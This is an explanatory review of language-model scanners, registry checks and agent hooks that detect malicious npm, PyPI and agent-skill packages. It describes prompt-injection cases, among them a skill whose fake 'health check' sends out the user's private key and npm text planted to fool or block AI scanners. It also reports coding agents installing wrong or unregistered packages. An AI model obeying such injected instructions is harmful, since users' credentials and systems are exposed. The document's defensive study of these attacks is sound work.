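The average F1 for the verdicts ranged from 0.40 for the smallest Gemma model to 0.99 for GPT-4.1. Most errors were false alarms. In about half of the combinations of model, prompt and temperature, more than half of the flagged files were harmless.

Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the average F1 from 0.74 to 0.23. Labeling every file malicious would have scored about 0.18. GPT-4.1 still had a perfect score with the examples, so the drop probably came from the smaller models. IntelGuard's examples may work better because the system chooses them for their similarity to the code being checked and includes an analyst's reasons.

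The verdict test used only 10 malicious files and 93 harmless ones, all from short packages. A model with a perfect score raised no false alarms on the 93 harmless files, but its true false-positive rate could still be about 3%.

The second test used 370 malicious packages in which researchers had already labelled the harmful lines. The models had to name the malicious behaviours in each package, choosing from 47 types in seven categories. With the best settings, the average F1 was 0.75 for the categories and 0.52 for the specific behaviours, compared with 0.91 for the verdicts. About 74% of the answers included both correct and invented behaviours and left out others that were present.

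The models missed 97% of the cases in which a package's name added a word to a popular package's name, which is understandable because the code alone doesn't show which packages are popular. The behaviours they invented often came from ordinary code, such as a normal setup file that a model reported as an attack during installation. The labels also had mistakes, such as marking a disabled line in one package as the attack when the model had correctly pointed to a command that would run.

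Ryan and colleagues recommend using models to select packages for human review, but not relying on them to explain what a package does. Wrong explanations would be a particular problem for gateways like Replit's, where the agent can use the explanation to choose a replacement package.

### CHASE: agents that use ordinary tools

*CHASE* describes a detector of malicious Python packages that divides the work among several agents. A supervisor, running on Qwen3 32B, reads the code, plans the investigation and writes the report. Two workers run on the smaller Qwen3 8B, one to unscramble hidden code and the other to investigate web addresses. A third model, Gemma 3 4B, converts the results into a fixed format.

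The supervisor keeps the findings in a shared record and gives each worker only what it needs for its task, so one worker's mistake is less likely to mislead the others. A single agent with the same 32B model and all the tools tended to lose focus and take unplanned actions, but the developers compared the two designs on only a few packages.

Ordinary software does the work that needs exact answers. It decodes and decrypts text, runs short pieces of code in a sandbox and downloads files. One tool checks a downloaded file by calculating its digital fingerprint and looking it up in VirusTotal, a service that collects security companies' verdicts. The fingerprint never passes through the model, which might miscopy a long random string.

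The test had 500 malicious packages and 2,500 harmless ones. On the first attempt, CHASE correctly flagged 492 of the malicious packages and ran out of time on the other eight, for a recall of 98.4%. It wrongly flagged two of the 2,475 harmless packages it finished, or 0.08%. Both contained insecure code, which CHASE misclassified as malicious. Within two more attempts, CHASE correctly classified all the packages that had timed out.

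CHASE's recall may be lower for a release that is only minutes old, because VirusTotal might have no record of a new attack. In one published example, CHASE decoded a hidden command, found a download link in it and learned from VirusTotal that seven security companies had already flagged the link. The test malware came from a collection of known malicious packages, so VirusTotal probably had similar records for other cases.

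CHASE also reads only the setup file, the file that runs when a program imports the package, and any files imported by that second file. Earlier research found that 87.6% of malicious Python packages start their attack during installation or import. Every package in the test had both a setup file and a file that runs on import, so the results don't show what happens when the malicious code is somewhere else.

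CHASE took a median of 273 seconds to analyze a package. It ran ten analyses at a time on one Nvidia H100 processor, so it finished a package about every 27 seconds. The models run locally, with no fee per package. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for the processor, each package would cost about 2.3 cents to analyze.

### A cheap scanner first

The npm benchmark study's advice to let a fast scanner choose what a slower one reads can save a lot of money when the slower one is a language model. *CHASE* recommends the same setup. If the first scanner has recall R₁ and the model confirms a share R₂ of the malware it receives, then

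recall = R₁ × R₂

The result can't exceed R₁, however good the model is. If the scanner costs c₁ per package, the model costs c₂, and the scanner flags a share f of all packages, the average cost per package is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

In the npm benchmark, GuardDog found 89.92% of the malware. The packages that both GuardDog and IntelGuard flagged made up 86.32% of the malware, so R₂ was about 96% (86.32 / 89.92). The table uses the earlier example of 100,000 releases, 240 of them malicious. It assumes that IntelGuard costs 1.8 cents per package, as it did in its Python test, and that GuardDog is free.

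| | IntelGuard reads everything | GuardDog first |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model reads | 100,000 | About 2,670 |
| Cost of the model | $1,800 | $48 |
| Malicious releases found | 225 | 207 |
| False alarms | About 1,500 | About 400 |

Running GuardDog first saves about $1,750 but misses 18 more malicious releases. Finding them would have cost about $97 each, which seems worth paying. A company that needs verdicts on 135 new releases a day, like Endor Labs, could have IntelGuard read them all for about $2.40 a day. For such a company, the drop in false alarms is a better reason to use two stages than the savings.

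The ceiling can also fall over time. If npm 12 leads attackers to abandon install scripts, GuardDog will send less of the malware to the model.

A first scanner that flags more packages raises the highest recall the pair can reach, but it spares the model less reading. With Packj's static mode in front of IntelGuard, recall was 92.66%, but Packj flags so many harmless packages that the model would have to read nearly everything.

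Zahan and colleagues tried using CodeQL, a code-analysis tool, to select which files GPT-4 would read. This reduced the number of files from 18,754 to 4,146 and the cost from $2,013.84 to $482.46. CodeQL alone found 97% of the malware, but the developers of its search rules had used the same malware collection. The researchers calculated the savings but did not report the combined recall. CodeQL missed 60 malicious packages and GPT-4 missed 90, so using them in sequence would have found between 93% and 96%, depending on how many both missed.

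*MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) filters the code inside each project instead. It discards files without sensitive function calls, then gives the model only the code connected to the remaining calls. On 2,168 GitHub projects, this reduced the cost from $86.25 to $5.19, or about a quarter of a cent per project. Recall on Python packages also rose, from 91.2% when the model read whole suspicious files to 96.9% when it read only the connected code. The filter can still discard an attack that makes no call on its list, but it doesn't clear a whole package just because the package matches no malware rule.

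### Speed, cost and the choice of model

The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published results. MalTotal's time and cost come from its test on GitHub projects.

| Detector and test | Models | Recall | False-positive rate | Time per package | Cost per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SocketAI, npm | GPT-4 | 96% | 0.1% | Not given | About 39 cents |
| Rebuilt SocketAI, npm benchmark | GPT-4.1 mini | 44% | 0.7% | 146 s | Not given |
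| Rebuilt SocketAI, Python | GPT-4.1 mini and nano | 87% | 6.5% | 114 s | 13.5 cents |
| IntelGuard, npm benchmark | GPT-4.1 mini | 94% | 1.5% | Not given | Not given |
| IntelGuard, Python | GPT-4.1 mini | 98.5% | 0.5% | 29 s | 1.8 cents |
| CHASE, Python | Qwen3 and Gemma 3 | 98.4% | 0.08% | 273 s | No fee; runs locally |
| MalTotal, Python | DeepSeek-V3 | 97% | 4.3% | 140 s | 0.24 cents |

IntelGuard was much cheaper in real use than in the test, presumably because typical uploads are smaller than the popular packages tested. When Guo and colleagues ran it on PyPI from July to October 2025, it took about 5.3 seconds and cost about 0.16 cents per package. At that price, reading all 100,000 releases in the earlier example would cost $160. During the PyPI run, IntelGuard found 54 malicious packages that nobody had yet reported.

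Even at five seconds per package, an agent that has to wait for 30 unfamiliar dependencies in turn waits two and a half minutes, so stored verdicts matter even more for language models than for GuardDog. CHASE is slow enough that a gateway would realistically have to scan releases as they are published, before an agent requests them.

All these models are older than the best available in late 2026, and some of the weaknesses clearly came from the model. GPT-3.5 hallucinated malicious behaviour in nearly empty files, including a README containing only "place holder", while GPT-4 correctly found nothing to analyse. The wide range of verdict scores in the Python evaluation also shows that a weak model can make a scanner useless.

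A newer model doesn't always improve a scanner. When Zhao and colleagues ran MalTotal with five models, GPT-4o had the highest F1 on Python packages, at 97.8%. The much newer Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest, at 90.9%, behind even GPT-3.5 Turbo. It found 95.2% of the malware but raised more false alarms. MalTotal's developers had chosen DeepSeek-V3 as its standard model, so the prompts may have suited some models better than others. IntelGuard's accuracy on Python packages fell only from 99.00% to 98.75% when its developers replaced GPT-4.1 mini with DeepSeek-V3.

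Other limits come from the scanning procedure and would remain with any model. SocketAI's model can't analyze the twenty-first file if it never receives it, and the second stage of a two-stage scanner can't detect malicious packages that the first stage has filtered out. Stronger models may need less help from retrieved cases when code is disguised, but they would still need outside data to identify popular packages or web addresses that attackers have used before.

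## Agent skill registries: scanning for injected text

The scanners described so far look for harmful code, but an agent also reads a package's text and may follow instructions in it. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes instructions for the agent into a package's description, documentation or skill file. This injected text works because a language model receives the user's request and the package's text together and cannot reliably tell which instructions came from the user.

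An agent skill is a bundle of written instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent a task. The main file is usually called `SKILL.md`. Skills are especially exposed to injected text because an agent loads them in order to follow them. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a malicious skill that claims to help with a popular Python library. It tells the agent to run a "health check" before starting, which reads the user's private key and sends it to the attacker. The user may never see this command, because agent programs often run commands classified as low-risk without asking.

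### Why code scanners miss it

A scanner like GuardDog looks for suspicious function calls and install scripts, but a malicious skill may have neither. Its author can describe in plain English what the agent should do, and the agent then writes and runs the code after the scan. Antivirus software does no better, because it mostly recognises known files, and rewording a skill's text produces a new file that it may not recognise. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and found that only about 10% included code files.

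Searching the text for commands doesn't distinguish injected text from harmless skills, because harmless skills also consist of commands to an agent. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) searched 64,324 ClawHub skills for signs of privileged actions, such as using credentials or running shell commands. They found at least one sign in 85% of the skills, and signs of shell commands in 58%.

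A skill that contains well-known injection phrases isn't necessarily malicious. One skill for detecting prompt injection includes several as examples. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *detecting-ai-model-prompt-injection-attacks* (2026), an audit of that skill, classifies them as test material and passes the skill.

A scanner therefore has to judge whether the instructions fit the skill's stated purpose. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that needs the user's login session to copy their meeting notes to local files. NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but the registry judged it clean, and Koc and colleagues agree. The same access would be alarming in a skill for formatting dates. In OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the main question is likewise whether a skill's name, summary, requested authority and contents match what users would reasonably expect.

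### Three scanners on one registry

The number of listings on ClawHub nearly doubled in three months, from about 33,400 in March 2026 to 65,175 on 22 June. Of those listings, 78% had neither a star nor a comment, so users had little besides the registry's automated scanners to help them judge a listing. Xiong and Zhang compared three of these scanners.

| Scanner | What it reads | Coverage | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
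|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | The skill's files, using about 70 antivirus engines and lists of bad web addresses | 97.2% | 25% | 51% | 15% |
| Static analysis | Text and code, which it compares with fixed patterns | 97.8% | 22% | 75% | 5% |
| Language-model scanner | Instructions, declared capabilities and metadata | 99.4% | 61% | 67% | 19% |

The descriptions of what each scanner reads come from Koc and colleagues. Xiong and Zhang don't name the scanner that uses a language model, but it may be SkillSpector, which the registry was using at the time.

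All three scanners covered 61,990 of the listings. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, but all three flagged only 446. The language-model scanner was the only one to flag 15,874. A flag is also a weak signal, because it nearly always means "suspicious" rather than "malicious". The language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and just one malicious. A gateway that refused every skill flagged by any scanner would refuse 39% of the listings that all three covered.

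Two reviewers with security experience labelled 180 skills by hand to find out which scanners were right. They flagged a skill if they found a definite concern that a person should look at, for example about privacy or money. The skills came from a pool of 276 whose files exactly matched an archive copy from March, and the rates in the table are estimates for that pool.

This standard covers much more than malware, which puts VirusTotal at a disadvantage. In Koc and colleagues' data, VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the registry had judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 14. But the registry uses VirusTotal's results in reaching its verdicts, so some of that agreement is circular.

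Since the scanners look at different things, they might be expected to do much better together. The published rates suggest otherwise. They imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved a flag:

| Rule | Found, of about 107 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the language-model scanner flags the skill | About 65 | About 32 |
| Refuse if any of the three flags it | About 70 | About 52 |

The two extra scanners add about five correct flags and 20 false ones, and the combination still misses about 37 skills. These numbers are rough because they are based on only 180 labels. The pool also excludes skills created or updated after March, which may be different.

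### What the registry does with a verdict

When ClawHub introduced VirusTotal scans, it automatically approved skills with a benign verdict and blocked downloads of those with a malicious one. OpenClaw told publishers that suspicious skills stayed available with a warning. Later, ClawHub's *Safety and Operations* described VirusTotal's results as supporting information that doesn't replace the registry's own analysis.

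The current audit combines SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner, and the registry's own ClawScan, which reviews the whole skill along with the other scanners' findings. A completed audit gives the skill one of four labels: Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. A separate risk level describes how much power the skill has. A skill that publishes posts from the user's account may get "Review" even if it works exactly as described.

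For an unattended agent, a gateway could accept only skills marked "Pass", at the price of refusing many useful ones.

A "Pass" label doesn't guarantee that a skill is safe either, as OpenClaw warns. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two malicious skills for users of the trading site TradingView, both published on 17 May 2026. In its screenshot of the ClawHub listings, one is labeled "Pass" and the other "Review".

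As on PyPI, signed-in users can report a listing. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, severe findings can put a skill or its publisher on hold, which may hide the skill until someone reviews it. Moderators can lift the hold if they confirm a false positive. Publishers can download the scan results for a blocked version, fix the problem and upload a new version. The registry may automatically ban a publisher whose record still looks abusive after a warning and a deadline.

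### SkillGate: patterns first, then a model

A gateway can also scan skills itself, without waiting for the registry. SkillGate, the open-source tool from Yang and colleagues, intercepts `npx skills add`, a common command for installing skills. It can also check skill text that an agent receives from outside tool servers while it is working. It scans a skill in three steps:

1. It searches the text for 530 patterns, such as the locations of credential files. If nothing matches, it accepts the skill.
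2. If something matches, it cuts out the match with 500 characters on either side. It sends these excerpts, up to 8,000 characters in total, to a language model, GPT-5.4 mini by default.
3. The model labels the skill safe, suspicious or malicious and gives a confidence score. Depending on the answer, SkillGate allows the skill, warns about it, quarantines it or blocks it.

Yang and colleagues tested SkillGate on 1,500 real harmless skill files and 150 malicious ones that the test set's creators wrote by hand. They also tested each of SkillGate's two parts separately, as well as two static scanners, ClawVet and Cisco's SkillScanner.

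| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SkillGate | 76.9% | 1.13% |
| SkillGate's patterns, without the model | 90.0% | 27.1% |
| The same model, reading every file in full | 80.4% | 1.76% |
| SkillScanner, static | 47.3% | 17.4% |
| ClawVet, static | 89.3% | 50.4% |

ClawVet found more of the malicious files than SkillGate, but only by flagging half of the harmless ones. SkillGate missed about 35 malicious files, of which 15 matched none of its patterns and its model classified the other 20 as harmless.

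Sending only excerpts to the model lowered recall slightly but reduced the text it had to process by 77%. Two-thirds of the files never reached the model. The average check took about 0.8 seconds, so SkillGate can run during an install.

The 1.13% false-positive rate is an average of three runs, which wrongly flagged 7, 24 and 20 harmless files. About ten borderline files got different verdicts between runs, so an agent that retries a refused install might succeed even though the skill has not changed. Storing the first verdict for each version would prevent this.

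SkillGate's recall is harder to trust than its false-positive rate, because the malicious files were not real attacks. Most of the test's eight attack categories involve commands or ways to disguise them, and SkillGate's patterns come largely from a catalogue of techniques for attacking computers. So it is probably better at detecting a skill that reads a password file than one that asks the agent, in ordinary prose, to omit a security check from the code it writes.

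### Malicious SkillBench: unfamiliar skills look malicious

In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 13 public collections into a larger test. They removed duplicates and 34 skills that some sources labelled malicious and others harmless. This left 7,505 malicious skills and 2,235 harmless ones.

The researchers trained simple classifiers on the words in each skill. When they tested the best one on a random fifth of the skills, it wrongly flagged 9.4% of the harmless ones. When they instead trained it on all but three of the collections and tested it on those three, it still found 95.6% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 340 of the 545 harmless ones (62.4%).

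The classifier had apparently learned how the harmless skills in its training collections were written, and treated other styles as malicious. A lack of harmless examples made this worse. When the researchers balanced the harmless and malicious classes, the false-positive rate fell to 43.3%, which is still far too high for a gateway.

Three existing scanners had different problems with the same held-back collections:

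| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco's scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector, without its language model | 0% | 0.6% |

No detector combined high recall with few false alarms. SkillFortify flagged harmless skills at twice the rate it flagged malicious ones, so a skill it flagged here was less likely to be malicious than one it didn't flag.

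The scanners received only each skill's main instruction text, not its other files, so the full products may do better. SkillSpector in particular normally uses a language model to judge the instructions, but some users may be running it without one. A scanning tool listed on pkg.go.dev, a directory of Go software, leaves SkillSpector's model off unless the user configures one.

### Why the three studies don't give a ranking

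The false-positive rates of SkillGate (1.13%), the registry scanner (19%) and the word classifier (62.4%) aren't directly comparable, because the three tests measured different things.

| Detector | What it was supposed to find | Share of such skills in the test | Harmless skills in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's language-model scanner | Anything that deserves a person's attention | About 39% | Unchanged ClawHub skills from March |
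| SkillGate | Handwritten attacks | 9% | Skills from public repositories |
| Word classifier | Skills that the source collections labelled malicious | 61% | Skills from collections it had never seen |

Flagging a powerful but honest skill with poor safeguards could count as correct in the first test and as a false alarm in the other two. Precision also falls when malicious skills are rarer, as it does for packages. SkillGate's precision was 87.5% in its own test. With the same recall and false-positive rate, it would be about 17% if only 0.3% of skills were malicious, the share ClawHub's automated verdicts gave in May.

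A scanner's settings matter just as much. Two of the studies appear to have tested Cisco's scanner. Yang and colleagues counted findings of medium severity or higher and reported a false-positive rate of 17.4%, while Wang and colleagues counted only high and critical findings and reported 1.1%. When Yang and colleagues also counted only high and critical findings, their rate fell to 1.3%, but recall fell from 47% to 7%. A fair ranking would require running all the detectors on the same skills with the same labels, as Guo and colleagues did for npm packages.

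### Text aimed at the scanner

A scanner that uses a language model has the same weakness as the agent it protects, because it has to read text that an attacker wrote. The Hacker News (2025) describes an npm package from February 2024 containing a sentence that has no effect on how the package works and is clearly meant to persuade AI scanners that the code is safe. The package had almost 19,000 downloads and was still available in December 2025. There is no evidence that the sentence fooled a scanner.

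A later attack tried to stop AI scanners from reaching any verdict. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a malicious npm package from the Shai-Hulud campaign. One of its files began with text meant to trigger a model's safety filter, so that the model would refuse to analyse the rest. Cohen, a researcher at JFrog, gave the file to several models. Some refused, while others read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text.

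When a filter replaced the model's answer, Cohen could see that the model had already noticed the suspicious code, so a more capable model might not help. The attack succeeds if the surrounding software treats a missing answer as a clean result.

AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, published in July 2026 and updated in August, predicts that attackers will increasingly hide such instructions in packages, possibly in comments, README files or test data, to fool AI scanners. The two npm packages are documented cases, but AWS doesn't name any package that contains such instructions.

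Cohen proposes four defences. The first is to mark the file clearly as material to analyse, not as a request. This is worth doing, but it relies on the model to keep the two separate, and prompt injection works by making the model confuse them.

The second is to treat a refusal as a missing verdict and send the file to another scanner, a sandbox or a person. This seems the most dependable of the four, because ordinary software can enforce the rule and planted text can't override it. However, a harmless file that triggers a refusal has to wait.

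Cohen also recommends keeping scanners that don't use a language model. The Shai-Hulud package was presented as containing only type definitions, which describe data for programmers' tools, but it had an install script. A simple rule could have flagged that mismatch regardless of the model's output.

The last proposal is to count an attempt to manipulate the scanner as evidence against the package. This is reasonable when the package has no reason to contain such text. But it should lead to a review rather than an automatic malware verdict, as the harmless skill with injection phrases shows.

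SkillGate's recall of 77% doesn't account for any of this. Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know that SkillGate is in use, so they didn't test it against attackers who adapt to it.

### Which gateways check for injected text

Of the companies whose gateways are covered in earlier sections, Socket and JFrog document a check for injected text in skills. Socket's *Skill* describes a high-severity alert for skills that try to override an agent's safety rules, and advises users to review the skill before running it. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* lists prompt injection as something its skill scanner looks for. The scan results feed into the same policies customers use for packages. Neither company gives a recall or false-positive rate for its check.

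Descriptions of other gateways mention no such check. Aikido's *Registry Proxy* covers known malware, new releases and patched versions of vulnerable packages. Thinkst checks a package's age, its upload method and whether it is on Thinkst's own allow or block lists. Datadog's wrapper relies on malware lists, vulnerability advisories and release dates. These gateways can still stop a package with injected text if it is very new or somebody has already reported it.

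Many skills never pass through a package gateway. An agent can get one from ClawHub, copy it from a code repository or receive it from a tool server, and a gateway that filters only npm and PyPI handles none of those downloads. To control skills, a company has to route them through a server that treats them as packages, as JFrog's does, or check them on the machine where the agent runs.

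## Checks inside the agent's own software

The program that runs an agent can inspect every command and file edit before it takes effect. This lets it check a package before the download begins, even if the download would bypass a gateway. The benefit of this check depends on what agents already notice on their own.

### What agents notice without help

In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) asked coding agents to set up small Python projects, without mentioning security. The researchers had altered each project's files so that an agent that followed them would install something unsafe. In June 2026, they tested nine combinations of program and model: Claude Code with three Claude models, GitHub's Copilot CLI with two of the same models, OpenAI's Codex CLI with three GPT models, and Cursor, which chose its own model.

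The full test had 2,070 runs. The table adds up the results of all nine combinations for the main kinds of problem. An agent got credit only if it avoided or reported the problem before installing the package.

| Problem | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong package name | 989 of 1,080 (92%) |
| Untrusted package source | 157 of 450 (35%) |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 |
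| Error message recommending the wrong package | 90 of 90 |

Agents know the names of popular packages well. Most of the 91 failures involved plausible alternative spellings, which Cursor tried to install in 28 of 30 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in none. In 68 of the 91, the agent pointed out the mistake after it had already run the install command, when real malware could already have done harm.

They were much worse at judging where a package came from. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught all 50 untrusted sources, but the other eight combinations together caught only 107 of 400. In some runs, Opus downloaded the package without installing it, read the code and then refused. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that models have seen many warnings about misspelled names, whereas extra package sources are normal in many companies' setups.

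No agent refused to install a vulnerable version, though Opus 4.8 in Claude Code named the vulnerability afterwards in 28 of 30 runs. A warning after the install is still useful if it reaches the user, because a vulnerable package does no harm until somebody exploits it. When npm itself printed such a warning, Opus 4.8 passed it on to the user in all 20 runs, but GPT-5.5 did so in only one.

Detection also depended on the program the model ran in. With identical project files, Opus 4.8 caught one untrusted registry in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught a different untrusted registry in all 10 runs in Copilot CLI but in none in Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before each command and the second to Copilot's security instructions. The test doesn't establish either explanation, because the two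 programs differ in many ways. Nobody was present to use the pause, which further weakens the first explanation.

### Instructions to the agent, and a check before the install

Security instructions helped only with the risks they mentioned. In one scenario with an untrusted source, the three models in Codex CLI caught the problem in none of 15 runs without a security instruction, 5 of 15 with a general reminder, and 14 of 15 with a specific rule about sources. The same instructions did not help with vulnerable versions. A separate instruction to check versions raised Sonnet 4.6's refusals from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10.

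Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a hook for Claude Code, a small program that runs automatically before each command and can block it. For `pip install` commands, the hook compares each package name with popular ones, confirms that the package exists and has been on PyPI for at least 30 days, and checks the source against a short list of trusted ones. It looks up specified versions in OSV and blocks a vulnerable one if a fixed version is available.

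The hook caught 10 of the 11 scenarios in its test, but the researchers had built it for those scenarios. It missed the one in which an error message recommended the wrong package, because the package was real and on PyPI. All the agents had refused to install it without the hook's help, since the project's own files didn't list it. The hook also flagged 5 of PyPI's 1,000 most downloaded packages because their names were one letter away from another popular name, which a list of exemptions could fix.

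The 30-day rule counts from a package's first release, unlike the age limits in Safe Chain and npm. A release an attacker published this morning would pass if the package itself was years old.

### Packages that nobody had registered

Agents can also encounter wrong names that nobody planted. Many websites now have a file called `llms.txt`, which describes the site for AI agents. Researchers examined 8,265 such files on 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies. On 120 of these domains, the files pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (August 2026).

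The researchers registered some of the names and published packages that reported back when somebody installed them. The first report from a Fortune 500 company arrived in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes all installed such packages. TechRadar doesn't say how many agents read the files and declined to install the packages, so an installation rate can't be calculated from these reports.

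Models invent names too, and the rate depends on the request. Tencent (2026) found that one widely used coding model, which it doesn't name, invented packages up to 40% of the time on some complex requests for unusual components. Churilov measured rates of only 3.6% to 5.0%, but counted package mentions across ordinary programming prompts. The risk seems small for a well-known library. Bagmar and Saraf gave seven models a project that used Celery, a popular Python tool, but didn't name the package in the project's documentation. All seven models chose the right package every time.

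A check that the package exists would have blocked about 99% of the invented names in Churilov's study. But it no longer blocks a name once somebody registers it, as the researchers did in the `llms.txt` experiment.

In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four package names that a recent paper had given as examples of names that models invent. All four existed on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. But `tabula` formats text tables and was last updated in 2012, while the PDF tool is called `tabula-py`. A gateway that checks for existence, age or malware would let `tabula` through because it is real, old and harmless, even when it is the wrong package.

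### YUL: checking what the agent writes down

YUL, a tool from researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, checks a dependency when the agent adds it to the project's manifest, before any install command. It works as a hook in Claude Code and as a plugin in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. When the agent tries to save a manifest, YUL extracts the dependencies and looks up each one's latest release in the registry. It then applies three rules:

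- If the manifest gives an exact version older than the latest, such as numpy 1.26.4 when 2.5.4 is out, YUL blocks the edit and names the latest version.
- If it gives a range that excludes the latest version, YUL blocks the edit and suggests a range that includes it.
- If the package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the edit and tells the agent to use a real one.

The agent can then correct the manifest and try again, and YUL checks the new attempt the same way. YUL also checks install commands that specify a version, but ignores those that don't, such as `npm install react`, because npm will choose the latest version.

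YUL has no separate check for vulnerabilities. It allows only the latest release, which usually contains the fixes for known ones. As a result, it rejects an older version that has no known vulnerability and accepts a latest version whose vulnerability nobody has fixed yet.

*YUL* reports a test with 60 programming tasks, ten for each of six package systems. Each task asked for a feature without mentioning a dependency. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each did every task three times with YUL and three times without, for 720 runs. The percentages exclude runs in which the agent never added the expected package.

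| | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated version without YUL | 42 of 146 runs (29%) | 54 of 139 runs (39%) |
| Same, for npm and PyPI only | 0 of 30 | 0 of 31 |
| Outdated choices that YUL corrected | 39 of 42 (93%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

YUL had nothing to correct for npm and PyPI, because the agents usually ran a command that picked the latest version or wrote a version range that allowed it. Well over half of YUL's corrections were in GitHub Actions, where no such command exists and both models wrote outdated versions from memory in every run. YUL therefore seems most useful outside npm and PyPI, the two registries that most package gateways cover first.

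There is much less evidence on invented package names. It comes from a single demonstration, in which the researchers told Claude Code to add a package that didn't exist and YUL blocked the edit.

An earlier version of YUL did less. It acted in nine of 20 small tasks described by CHAINS (2026), the KTH project behind it. It ignored version ranges and missed packages that the agent added through npm's own command. It also allowed edits when it couldn't reach the registry, which kept the agent working during an outage but left any packages added then unchecked.

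### When the newest version is the wrong one

The test measured which package version ended up in the manifest. It didn't measure extra time, extra model use, or whether the finished program worked, so the check's effect on the agent's task is mostly unknown.

In most runs of one Kotlin task, both agents deliberately chose an old release because the project had to run on Java 7. YUL moved all 22 of DeepSeek's outdated Maven projects, probably including some from the Kotlin task, to the newest release. If so, the test counted those updates as successes even though they may have broken the projects' main requirement.

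In 11 runs, DeepSeek also treated YUL's message as a possible prompt injection, partly because the recommended versions were newer than its training data. This caused two of YUL's five failures. The suspicion was reasonable because OpenCode showed the message as an error from the file-writing tool, without identifying its source. Opus didn't raise this concern. Claude Code labels such messages as coming from a hook, and its system prompt tells the model to treat them as if the user had sent them. A gateway probably needs a similar trusted channel if agents are to follow its advice.

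YUL's main rule also conflicts with age limits. If an agent had specified axios 1.14.0 during the March attack, YUL would have blocked the edit and recommended 1.14.1, the malicious version. If Safe Chain had also been running, it would have refused 1.14.1, so no exact version would have passed both tools. A range such as `^1.14.0` would have passed both, because YUL accepts any range that includes the latest version, and an age limit can then make npm install an older one. YUL could avoid the conflict by recommending the newest version that the company's gateway allows.

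### ZitPit: permission in stages

An agent often needs to know whether an unfamiliar package does what its task requires. Allowing the package gives its code everything on the machine, while refusing it ends the attempt. Taylor, Brousseau and colleagues (2026), in *ZitPit*, propose a range of permissions between the two:

| Permission | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Download only | Storing the file, but running nothing |
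| Unpack | Opening the archive so that scanners can read it |
| Build without network | Running build code in a controlled environment with no general network access |
| Test without secrets | Running tests in isolation, with no passwords or keys |
| Run for development | Normal use on a developer's machine |
| Run on a build server | Automated use, after stricter identity checks |

A package can also be blocked outright. Each decision is recorded with the exact version, the evidence and an expiry date, so an administrator can withdraw a permission if the package later turns out to be malicious.

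The stages suit an unknown package because they limit the damage it can do before anyone knows whether it is safe. If wrongly approving a package does 99 times the harm of wrongly refusing it, as in the comparison of registries and gateways, it is right to refuse when the chance of malware is above 1%. If testing the package in isolation, without secrets, makes the two errors equally harmful, that threshold rises to 50%. The agent can then reasonably test a package with a 5% chance of being malicious, but should not give it access to the user's credentials. The test may also show that the package doesn't do the job, and then nobody has to review it.

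However, isolation can block network access that some legitimate packages, such as Puppeteer, need during installation. Malware can also stay inactive during a test and run later, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, so passing a test is weak grounds for giving a package full permissions.

The paper lists ZitPit's support for npm and PyPI packages as "Planned" as of April 2026, and its measurements cover only requests to Git repositories. Across five repositories, a direct request for the list of available versions took a median of 433 to 1,062 milliseconds. ZitPit answered the same request in 32 to 44 milliseconds from copies on disk and in 13 to 16 from memory. It can therefore serve approved material quickly, but the timings exclude the first check of unknown material and full downloads. The paper gives no malware detection rate.

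### Inside the agent or on the network

When a network gateway receives a request for `tabula`, it has no information showing that the user wanted to read a PDF. Software inside the agent has access to the user's request, the project's files and the command, so it could detect that the package doesn't match the task. The hooks tested so far barely use this context, because they mostly compare names and versions with outside lists. The models did use it when they refused the package from the error message.

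A check inside the agent can also correct a mistake sooner. Replit's filter explains a block to the agent too, but only after the agent tries to install the package. YUL can act before the agent writes any code that depends on the wrong version, so there should be less to undo.

The main weakness of these checks is coverage. YUL reads the manifest, and Bagmar and Saraf's hook reads the command. The malicious dependency in the axios attack appeared in neither place, so neither tool would have examined it. Bagmar and Saraf's hook also can't check an install whose command doesn't name the packages. A hook in Claude Code doesn't run when a developer types the command in another window or when an editor extension updates itself, which Endor Labs found happens often.

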